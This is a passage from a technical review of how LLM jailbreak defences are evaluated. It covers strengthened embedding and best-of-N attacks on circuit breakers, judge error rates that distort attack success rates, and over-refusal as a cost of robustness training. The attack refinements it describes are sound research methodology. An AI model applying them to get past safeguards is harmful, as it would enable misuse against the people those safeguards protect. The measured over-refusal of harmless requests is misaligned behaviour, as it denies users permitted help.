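1. They replaced the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient, as CAT does.
2. They started the search from a meaningful instruction. The original search started from a row of identical letters, and the models would begin the harmful answer as intended and then continue with more of those letters.
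3. They collected 20 responses per request during the search, and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3 without extra computation. With the third, both rates reached 100%. Schwinn and Geisler used the original paper's code and HarmBench's judge, and did no further tuning. They also read 20 random responses for both models and found one false success, on a request where the attack had succeeded with other responses. Among 20 recorded failures, they found three actual successes. Judge errors therefore do not explain the result.

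The original claim of high robustness to embedding attacks was wrong, but only part of the correction came from adapting the attack to circuit breakers. The new optimiser is a general fix that a standard attack could have included from the start. The new starting point came from observing that these particular models failed to finish their answers, although it might help against others too. The third change, scoring the best of 20 responses instead of a single response, accounts for 43 of the 84 points on Mistral and 48 of the 90 on Llama 3. Only the rates before this change measure the same thing as the original ones.

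### What happened to the ranking

Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attacks had a 100% success rate against models with circuit breakers, and also against three models without them (Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B). Because every model scored 100%, the test can't measure differences between them, so it doesn't establish that circuit breakers do nothing against embedding attacks.

The improved one-shot attack's success rates of 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 would be more useful for a comparison, but Schwinn and Geisler give no matching rates for undefended models. The three undefended models also differ from the ones to which Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers, which were later instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama. An attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time on a base model, so circuit breakers reduce the improved attack's success rate by at most 43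 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3. Under the original attack, the reductions were 76 and 71 points. Circuit breakers may therefore retain an advantage, but if we take the improved attack as the standard, the original evaluation overstated it by at least 33 points on Mistral and 23 on Llama 3.

The comparison with R2D2 is even less certain. In the original tests, the embedding attack succeeded on 46.3% of requests against R2D2, about three times its rate against circuit breakers on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler did not run their attack on R2D2, so there is no basis for ranking R2D2 first by comparing its old 46.3% with the new 57.2% or 100%. The weaker attack might have failed on R2D2 for the same reasons.

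How much the result matters in practice depends on who has the weights. A customer of a closed model can send only text, so Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing such models. Zou and colleagues made much the same point in their original paper. The threat is more relevant to models with public weights, although anyone who holds the weights could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check, because if an unlimited embedding attack fails often, the evaluation probably has a fault.

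Text attacks are better evidence for closed models, and circuit breakers have a mixed record against them. In the 50-response test described in the previous section, GCG broke only 11% of requests on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. But GCG usually targets the kind of stock opening that these models avoid, so a better attack may succeed more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including circuit breakers. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

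### Comparable tests and strong tests

A fixed suite is a good way to compare two defences on known attacks. If both start from the same base model and face the same attack code, a difference in ASR is unlikely to come from one attacker trying harder. But developers can see the suite and train on its requests or attacks. They can also block a particular prompt once it becomes well known. The hand-written template in JailbreakBench succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna and none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. A 0% success rate on a well-known prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a new one.

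Adaptive attacks avoid this problem, and a successful one shows that some input defeats the defence. When one fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may have given up too early. Researchers rarely put the same effort into attacking each defence, so the results are hard to use for ranking defences.

Unequal effort can have a large effect. Suppose two defences are equally good, and every new idea for an attack has an independent 20% chance of breaking either of them. If a research group tries ten ideas on the first defence and two on the second, the first has an 89% chance of being broken and the second 36%. If the first is broken and the second survives, the second's developers can truthfully report that it withstood adaptive attacks and the first did not. Developers have an incentive to stop early when attacking their own new defence, but the bias can also run the other way. A well-known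 defence such as circuit breakers attracts more critics than an obscure one, and may acquire a worse record for that reason alone. Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across the 12 defences.

Counting computation solves only part of this problem. The log in *AdversariaLLM* separates the computation spent on finding a prompt from the computation spent on sampling answers, which makes it easier to give two defences equal compute budgets, but it does not record the time a researcher spent studying how one of them works. Similarly, JailbreakBench reports an average of 25 queries per request for the random-search attack on Llama 2, but that number leaves out the queries used to develop the template and find a good starting suffix.

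A fairer comparison would start with a fixed suite, then use the same amount of computation and expert time to attack each defence, and publish the unsuccessful attempts too. Researchers could also run every attack developed for one defence on all the others, and report each defence's worst-case rate across the whole pool. In the case above, this would mean running the revised embedding attack on R2D2 and the two original base models, with both one response and 20 responses per request. Pooling doesn't fully equalise the effort, since an attack tuned to circuit breakers will usually work best against circuit breakers. But it would prevent a defence from ranking first only because nobody had tried the newer attack on it.

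## How judges create and hide differences

Two defended models can get different attack success rates (ASRs) under the same attacks and budget because the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. Judges also use different definitions of success, so two judges can label the same response differently and each be correct by its own definition.

### What each kind of judge counts

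Keyword judges only check for refusal phrases. A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label responses. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that outputs yes or no. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions but no extra training. People are the slowest and most expensive judges, and researchers usually treat their labels as the truth when testing automatic judges.

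StrongREJECT can refer to either of two judges. One is a rubric by Souly and colleagues that any capable model can apply, and the other is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B. Two papers that report StrongREJECT scores may therefore have used different judges.

Written rules can treat short answers differently. The HarmBench classifier's instructions, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reprints, don't count vague or very short responses as successes. When Hughes and colleagues reviewed responses by hand, they counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, however incomplete, because even a small piece might enable misuse. A two-sentence answer with one useful fact could therefore count as a success only under the second rule.

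Judges also disagree about responses that neither refuse nor help. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), graders sort responses into refusals, evasions and compliance. A keyword judge would usually count an evasion as a successful attack, while a judge that looks for harmful content would not. Three decisions made after the labelling changed one grader's non-refusal rate by 16.3 percentage points on the same responses.

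The choice of judge had a much larger effect on the translation attack from Nguyen and colleagues. Its success rate was 96.0% with the keyword judge but 2.7% when Qwen3 30B applied the StrongREJECT rubric. A trained classifier gave 62.7% and, like the keyword judge, ranked the attack first of the eight. But the classifier was stricter than the rubric judge on DeepInception, the attack with a fixed fictional scenario, giving it a success rate of 0% compared with the rubric judge's 37.3%. When an attack produced several responses, a separate model chose which one the classifier scored, so some of the disagreement may come from that choice. Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three target models under every judge.

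Judges can even disagree about whether an attack raises or lowers the success rate. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes an attack that presents a harmful request as a piece of art to critique. This framing raised the success rate under five judges that look for harmful content, but lowered it by 33.7 points under the StrongREJECT judge on the eight models that judge scored. The paper attributes most of this reversal to the rubric, which measures whether the response answered the prompt, not whether the prompt was harmful.

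### From judge errors to attack success rates

Let α be the true success rate, as an ideal judge would measure it. A real judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it records as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it records as successes. With one response per request, a recorded success is either a real success that the judge caught, with probability TPR·α, or a failure that it misread, with probability FPR·(1 − α). The expected ASR is the sum:

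$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still favour one of them. In their example, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On model A, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16. On model B, they are 0.90 and 0.30. The expected ASRs are

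$$A:\ 0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46, \qquad B:\ 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

B appears 14 points more vulnerable than A, although the models are equally robust. If attacks on B truly succeeded only 40% of the time, its expected measured ASR would be 54%, so B would still look less robust than A even though it is more robust.

A judge that makes the same errors on both models does less damage. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

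$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_A)-\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_B) = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, the better model still has the lower expected ASR, but the gap shrinks.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The table gives each judge's error rates and the ASR it would report. I calculated the last two columns from Gao's figures for precision (the share of recorded successes that are real) and recall (the TPR).

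| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The three prompted judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better. In tests for JailbreakBench, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B both agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the judge because its weights are public.

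False positives distort the results most when a model rarely fails. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates from the table, a model with a true success rate of 5% would get an ASR of about 20%, and one with a true rate of 1% would get about 17%, so a fivefold improvement would look small. These error rates also depend on which responses are being judged. Chao and colleagues measured an FPR of 26.8% for the same classifier on a set that included 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

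### False positives over many attempts

When an attack gets credit for its best response, false positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If the judge wrongly flags each failed response with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

With f = 1% and K = 100, this is 63%. A model that never complied with anything would get an ASR of 63%.

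Small differences between models accumulate in the same way. Suppose two defended models never comply, but the judge's FPR is 0.1% on one and 1% on the other. Their ASRs look almost the same with one response per request, but are 10% and 63% with 100 responses. A judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, so they accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts.

Judges' results can differ widely when each request is tried many times. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 100 times each, the rubric judge recorded at least one success on half of the requests, the trained classifier on 80%, and the keyword judge on all of them. Some responses that the keyword judge counted as successes were incoherent.

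Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per request. At that number, a judge that mistakes one in 10,000 failed responses for a success could produce an attack success rate (ASR) of 63% even if every attempt failed. The researchers therefore read every response that their judge, a prompted GPT-4o, had flagged as successful. False successes often restated the request, were too short to be useful, or contained attempts to decode the scrambled text instead of an answer to it. The researchers added automatic filters, including a minimum of 50 words, so that the attack would not stop at such responses.

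Stopping an attack too early can bias the result in the other direction. If the attack stops because the judge wrongly marks a response as a success, and a human reviewer later rejects that response, the request counts as unbroken, even though more attempts might have broken it. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at high numbers of attempts. A judge with many false positives can therefore make a model look too vulnerable before human review and too robust after it.

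### Why robustness training is a special risk

Developers usually test their judges on responses from ordinary models. Robustness training changes how a model writes, so a judge may have to score responses unlike any it was tested on.

Style alone can change a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. People then relabeled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. On the story-style rewrites, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%, and its FPR fell from 22% to 14%. By the formula above, the ASR it reported would drop from 55% to 39% with no change in harm. With Llama Guard 3, another trained classifier, the ASR would rise slightly, from 54% to 58%.

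Refusals are a more direct concern, because most robustness training methods teach models to produce them. Gao put a single refusal sentence in front of responses that the judges had correctly labelled harmful. The three prompted judges changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of these responses, while the HarmBench classifier did so on only 0.4%. Some prompted judges, like keyword judges, can therefore label a response harmless when the model apologises before complying.

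Circuit breakers can leave the model writing gibberish, which a judge may count as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the judge in the Generation Exploitation study flagged responses containing only end-of-text or unknown-word symbols, which the researchers had to filter out. A judge may also dismiss a response as gibberish even though it gave useful information before breaking down.

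Even people can find such responses hard to grade. Hughes and colleagues print ten successful attacks on Cygnet, a Gray Swan system that combines circuit breaking with other defences. Many of the responses end with a notice that the system has cut the model off. In one, the model mistook a scrambled spelling of "website" for the name of a fictional cipher. It gave instructions for deciphering it, mixed with material about the attack the user had asked for. The reviewers counted this response as a success because they accepted any useful snippet, but a reviewer who required a usable answer might not have.

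Beyer and colleagues state that judges have a higher false positive rate on circuit-breaker models than on baseline models, citing *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes and colleagues. The claim is plausible, but neither the main text of that paper nor its appendix on false positives gives separate rates for circuit breakers and other models. The main text reports an ASR, after human review, of 52% on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and 94% on a Llama 8B model without them. If the judge did produce more false positives on the circuit-breaker model, the attack would have stopped too early more often, and the 52% would be an underestimate. Without review, the same false positives would have made circuit breakers look worse than they are.

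### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of judges' and people's ratings of jailbreak responses. It used 100 HarmBench requests to test five attacks on four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen3 32B. The attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, and a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback during its search.

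People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. As in the HarmBench criteria, they rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its plan would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

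They labelled only responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, because most attack attempts end in obvious refusals and labelling those would have used up the budget. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises. If so, people judged only 22% of the flagged responses harmful. That figure depends on how many responses came from each attack and model, so it isn't the judge's precision in general.

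The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of attack and model. Random guessing would be right half the time, and many of the judges did little better. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those from the 27B Gemma model. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

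Changing the score threshold for counting an attack as successful did not solve the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 48% under the judge-guided version of GCG to 64% under ordinary GCG. Random scoring would give 50%.

Judges could still be accurate on most responses despite these results. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 950 are plain refusals that every judge gets right and 50 are unclear. A judge that gets 55% of the unclear ones right has an overall accuracy of almost 98%. The 55% figure matters more for an ASR, because the unclear responses largely decide which attacks count as successful. But the audit doesn't show how often judges flag ordinary refusals, or how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the responses it had passed.

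Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues corrected the published kind of ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. This is expected of an attack that makes thousands of attempts, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

The audit is less informative about how defences rank, because none of the four models had received the kind of robustness training compared here. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that judges may do even worse on circuit breakers.

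### Comparisons between models

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two judges score the same 5,269,564 responses. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower ASRs than the HarmBench classifier, as they expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap varied by up to 24 points across models and 25 points across attacks, so the choice of judge can change how defences rank. It differed noticeably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so giving two defences the same base model doesn't guarantee that changing the judge will shift their ASRs equally.

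The study had no human labels for these responses, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. A request also counted as broken if any prompt from the search worked, so small differences between the judges on each response can add up over many prompts.

Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues re-examined the jailbreak results for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. They read the automated scores off a chart in a paper that also gave results from human labels in an appendix.

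| Judge | o1, safe responses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safe responses | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 87.5% | 78.9% | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| Human | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally robust. Chance looks like a poor explanation for the gap measured by the automated judge, but it could easily explain the gap measured with human labels. The automated judge underestimated Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5. The significance test could not detect these errors because it assumes every verdict is correct and only checks whether 313 prompts are enough to distinguish the gap from chance.

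The human-labeled test was too small to show whether the two models differ in robustness. Beyer and colleagues consider the original paper's overall findings sound because that paper also used larger internal datasets.

### What would help

Reporting results from several judges is the easiest remedy, since running a judge takes little compute compared with running an attack. If defence A beats defence B under one judge and loses under another, readers know to be careful. Agreement between judges is less reassuring, because in the audit their average scores did not clearly match human ratings, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The final judge should also differ from any judge that guided the attack or selected a defence's training data.

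Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check a small sample by hand, such as 100 responses. This is enough to catch large problems. If 80 of 100 flagged responses turn out to be harmful, the standard error on the judge's precision is about 4 points. But a sample this small can't validate a best-of-100 rate, which an FPR of 1% seriously distorts. At that FPR, a sample of 100 failed responses would contain no false positives 37% of the time. The sample should also include responses the judge did not flag, to catch harmful ones it missed.

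Human reviewers have to apply the same rules to everything they compare. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a jailbreak by a human attacker needed approval from two reviewers and then from GPT-4o, while an automated attack needed only one reviewer and GPT-4o. The researchers wanted a cautious estimate of what human attackers could do, and the stricter rule worked against their own conclusion. They also found that GPT-4o missed none of the harmful responses to automated attacks but missed some of those to human attacks, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of attack may not hold for another.

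Correcting for precision works well when false positives are the main problem. In Gao's data, multiplying the HarmBench classifier's 53% by its precision of 0.835 gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. The same correction slightly lowers the 8% from Qwen2.5 7B and can't restore the successes that judge missed.

Precision also falls as models become more robust, because there are fewer real successes among the false ones. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates unchanged, its precision would be only 24% on a model with a true success rate of 5%. Anyone who used the 0.835 from Gao's data would correct that model's ASR from 20% to 17%, still more than three times the truth. Solving the earlier formula for α avoids this:

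$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This version also accounts for missed successes, but it applies to single responses and needs a TPR and an FPR measured on each defence. It becomes unstable when the two rates are close, as they are for a judge that performs close to chance.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently had a 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. But on a request that the model never answers, all ten flags would be false positives, so collecting more flags doesn't replace reading the responses.

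They also propose using requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges assessed most accurately raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a caption in the paper gives the starting figure as 53%). Some of this gain is automatic, because they selected the requests using judges' accuracy on the same data. Judges also do better on some kinds of harm than others, so a test set chosen to be easy to judge may leave out subtle harms that developers care about.

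A common defence of automated judges is that they are the only practical option at scale. Beyer and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own position, adding that language is ambiguous and that judges keep improving. Having people read five million responses is impractical, and people also make mistakes. Two annotators who labelled 80 of Gao's altered responses disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the added refusal sentence had misled one of them.

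People can compare two defences by reading only some of the responses. An automated judge can discard the obvious refusals, and people can read the flagged responses for each request until they confirm a success, plus a random sample of the rest. Reading five responses for each of 100 requests comes to 500 responses per defence. This is modest work compared with running a full GCG attack on every request, and it would have been enough to change the conclusion about o1 and Claude.

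## Over-refusal and loss of capability

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. Ranking training methods by ASR therefore also requires a compliance rate, the share of harmless requests that a model answers.

Some real methods come close to this extreme. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods and had GPT-4o rate how far each model complied with jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.43 to 0.12 with circuit breakers and to 0.08 with representation bending (RepBend), which changes the model's internal activations on harmful text. But the RepBend model refused 88% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the original model and the one with circuit breakers each refused about 11%.

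### Three costs and their tests

Robustness training can make a model refuse harmless requests, lose knowledge or reasoning ability, or give worse answers to the requests it still accepts, and each of these effects needs a separate test.

XSTest, OR-Bench and CoCoNot measure over-refusal. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to compare LAT, ReFAT and DAT. OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a 20% sample of OR-Bench, which contains 16,072 prompts. CoCoNot also covers reasons other than safety for declining a request, and includes requests that a model should answer.

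MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use a judge model to assess the quality of written answers to open-ended questions. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench and compares it with another model's answer in AlpacaEval.

| Cost | Tests | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | XSTest, OR-Bench, CoCoNot | Poor answers that still count as compliance |
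| Losing knowledge or reasoning | MMLU | Refusals in ordinary conversation |
| Worse or broken answers | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Refusals of requests that merely look harmful |

The judge that scores the attacks can't also measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* explains that a harmfulness classifier will correctly label a needless refusal as safe. That study counts refusal phrases instead, although this misses gibberish replies.

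### Why a multiple-choice score can stay flat

Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template. Robustness training mostly teaches refusals in the chat format, so a model may refuse a question in conversation but answer it when it is given as plain text. Some tests, such as the science test ARC, only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model writes nothing and cannot refuse.

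Xhonneux and colleagues found over-refusal in R2D2 when they tested CAT. R2D2 scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3 of the related chat model Zephyr 7B. They then gave both models 40 harmless requests in the chat format, such as how to bake a chocolate cake. Zephyr answered all 40 and R2D2 answered 17.

With the chat template turned on for MMLU, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, or about 5%, and Zephyr refused none. R2D2 refused 58% of the 40 harmless requests, probably because of their wording. Like HarmBench's training requests, they were mostly commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

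This sensitivity to phrasing can also make a model less safe. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded harmful requests politely, R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them, although GCG had not succeeded on any of the 40 requests they tested. This compliance would not show up in a robustness test that uses only commands, nor would the over-refusal show up in a usefulness test that uses only polite questions.

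An even larger gap appeared when Chua and colleagues applied RepBend to Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.3% on MMLU and by about one point on the GSM8K maths test. But their judge marked the model's responses to every harmless prompt in XSTest and CoCoNot as refusals, and its MT-Bench score fell from 0.82 to 0.10 out of 1. The judge also counted off-topic and empty responses as refusals, so the model may have been broken rather than overcautious. They wrote their own version of RepBend because the original training script did not run on their software, and the original might do better.

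### What the main methods cost

CAT avoided most of R2D2's over-refusal on Zephyr, but it reduced the share of the 40 harmless requests that Phi-3-mini answered from 97.5% to 65%. With CAPO, the version without retain data, Phi-3-mini answered 90%. The paper reports 99% for Zephyr with CAT, which is impossible with 40 requests, so the model must have answered either 39 or all 40. Zephyr with CAT also refused 217 MMLU questions when the chat template was on. Although it answered more harmless requests than R2D2, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74.

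R2D2 did much better in the LAT paper than in Xhonneux and colleagues' evaluation. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained it on Llama 2 7B Chat, and it answered 93.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, compared with 97.6% for the original Llama model. The gap between the two papers is most likely due to the starting model, since the released R2D2 did not begin as a chat model. The number of training steps also matters, as Lan and colleagues' R2D2 run showed. The other methods in the LAT paper answered between 93.6% and 96.2% on Llama 2, with standard errors of about 2 to 4 points, so the differences are too small to rank them.

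On Llama 3 8B, the combination of refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, although the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The compliance rate alone would not have shown this loss of capability.

Circuit breakers had little effect on capability scores but a larger effect on refusals. Zou and colleagues report that MT-Bench scores fell by 0.07 on Mistral 7B and 0.05 on Llama 3 8B, and that the average over six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most half a point. On 500 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. The Mistral increase is only seven requests and may be chance. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the 500 requests.

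### Recent comparisons on the same model

Chua and colleagues tested several methods on the same base models, and the table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. HARC, their own method, trains the model so that its internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing occur together. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Harmfulness, 0–1 | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | MMLU | MT-Bench, 0–1 |
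|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 69.9% | 0.755 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% | 69.9% | 0.706 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 5.4% | 69.8% | 0.774 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 69.8% | 0.772 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 80.5% | 69.7% | 0.516 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 22.1% | 70.0% | 0.709 |

DPO has the lowest harmfulness score in the table, but it refused almost half of XSTest's safe prompts. MMLU scores don't reflect this over-refusal, since they differ by only 0.3 points across all six rows. Small differences in the table mean little because each row comes from one training run and HARC's developers trained the competing models themselves.

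Papers can also report different amounts of over-refusal for the same method. In this table, circuit breakers refused about as often as the original model, though the original recipe trains on XSTest prompts, which may help on that test. But *ASGuard* (2025) reports that circuit breakers on Llama 3.1 reached an ASR of 0% and refused so many harmless requests that their R-Score, a measure of how well the model otherwise performs, fell to 30.6. ASGuard's own method scored 71.8. The two papers probably trained circuit breakers to different strengths, so neither result shows how much over-refusal the method causes in general.

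Two over-refusal tests can rank the same pair of models differently. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer a jailbreak as it would answer the plain request. This cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%, while DPO cut it to 3.5%. The consistency-trained model answered fewer safe XSTest prompts than the DPO model (77.9% against 83.7%), but more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks (73.1% against 63.8%). The tests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so chance could explain either difference.

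The original Gemini model answered 89.5% and 98.1% of the prompts on these tests, so both methods substantially reduced how often it answered. Irpan and colleagues left out the borderline harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent over-refusal, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. Adding those examples might make the reduction much smaller.

Over-refusal scores also depend on the judge. Irpan and colleagues checked 104 of a judge's verdicts, mostly on hard cases, about whether a model had refused a harmless request. They agreed with 79% of these verdicts, compared with 91% of the verdicts they checked on harmful requests.

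### Comparing at equal compliance

The simplest fair way to compare methods is to adjust them until they answer the same share of harmless requests, then compare their ASRs. For example, two hypothetical methods, A and B, might each be applied to the same base model with light or heavy training.

| Invented results | ASR | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, light training | 27% | 95% |
| Method A, heavy training | 8% | 80% |
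| Method B, light training | 12% | 95% |
| Method B, heavy training | 2% | 80% |

Suppose A's developers publish only their heavily trained model, which has an ASR of 8% at 80% compliance, and B's developers publish only their lightly trained model, which has an ASR of 12% at 95% compliance. A then ranks first, but only because its published model makes four times as many needless refusals (20% against 5%). When compliance is equal, B has the lower ASR, with 12% against A's 27% at 95% compliance and 2% against 8% at 80% compliance.

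If nobody can retrain the models, signal detection theory offers a rough substitute. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,],$$

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. In the example, the published version of A has H = 92% and F = 20%, so d′ is about 2.2. B has H = 88% and F = 5%, so d′ is about 2.8. B is better at telling the requests apart, and A refuses more of everything.

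The formula can also estimate what A's ASR would be at B's compliance rate. With F at 5% and d′ unchanged, A would refuse about 73% of harmful requests, which gives the 27% ASR in the table. I invented the numbers to fit the formula, and real models may not follow it. The formula assumes that the two kinds of request have bell curves of equal width, and that weaker training would change only the readiness to refuse. It also counts every non-refusal of a harmful request as a successful attack.

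Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes at similar refusal rates. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations and stop a response when it looks harmful. They adjusted each probe's threshold until the model refused about as many WildChat requests as the one with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, all versions refused 6.2%. The average attack success rate over five attacks was 9.0% with the simpler probe, 6.8% with the better one and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not optimise against the probes, which should have favoured the probes. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that circuit breakers did better against these attacks.

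### Trade-off curves

A comparison at one compliance rate may not hold at another. A trade-off curve shows the ASR at many compliance rates. As with the curves for attack budgets, one method is better overall only if its ASR is lower at every compliance rate.

Defences with an adjustable setting are easy to compare at fixed levels of lost usefulness. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports safety at several such levels for a defence that acts while the model runs. On Gemma 2B under the PAIR attack, safety rose from 0.30 to 0.68 as a usefulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Raising safety further to 0.93 reduced usefulness to 0.48, so the second safety gain was smaller than the first but lowered usefulness by 0.16 rather than 0.06.

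*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found a very different curve for filters that guard models with image input. Lowering the permitted over-refusal from 40% to 35% raised the lowest achievable ASR from 49% to 66%, but permitting up to 80% over-refusal did not lower it below 49%. Measuring only two points on this curve could therefore suggest a steep trade-off or none, depending on the points chosen.

Training methods are harder to compare by their curves of robustness against usefulness because each point requires training another model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying the attack size ε and the loss setting β. The models ranged from very robust with no usefulness left to less robust than the original and slightly more useful. Their main text associates larger attacks with more robustness and less usefulness, but their appendix describes the reverse. They also measured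 usefulness with MMLU, so the curve could miss over-refusal.

### Stating an exchange rate

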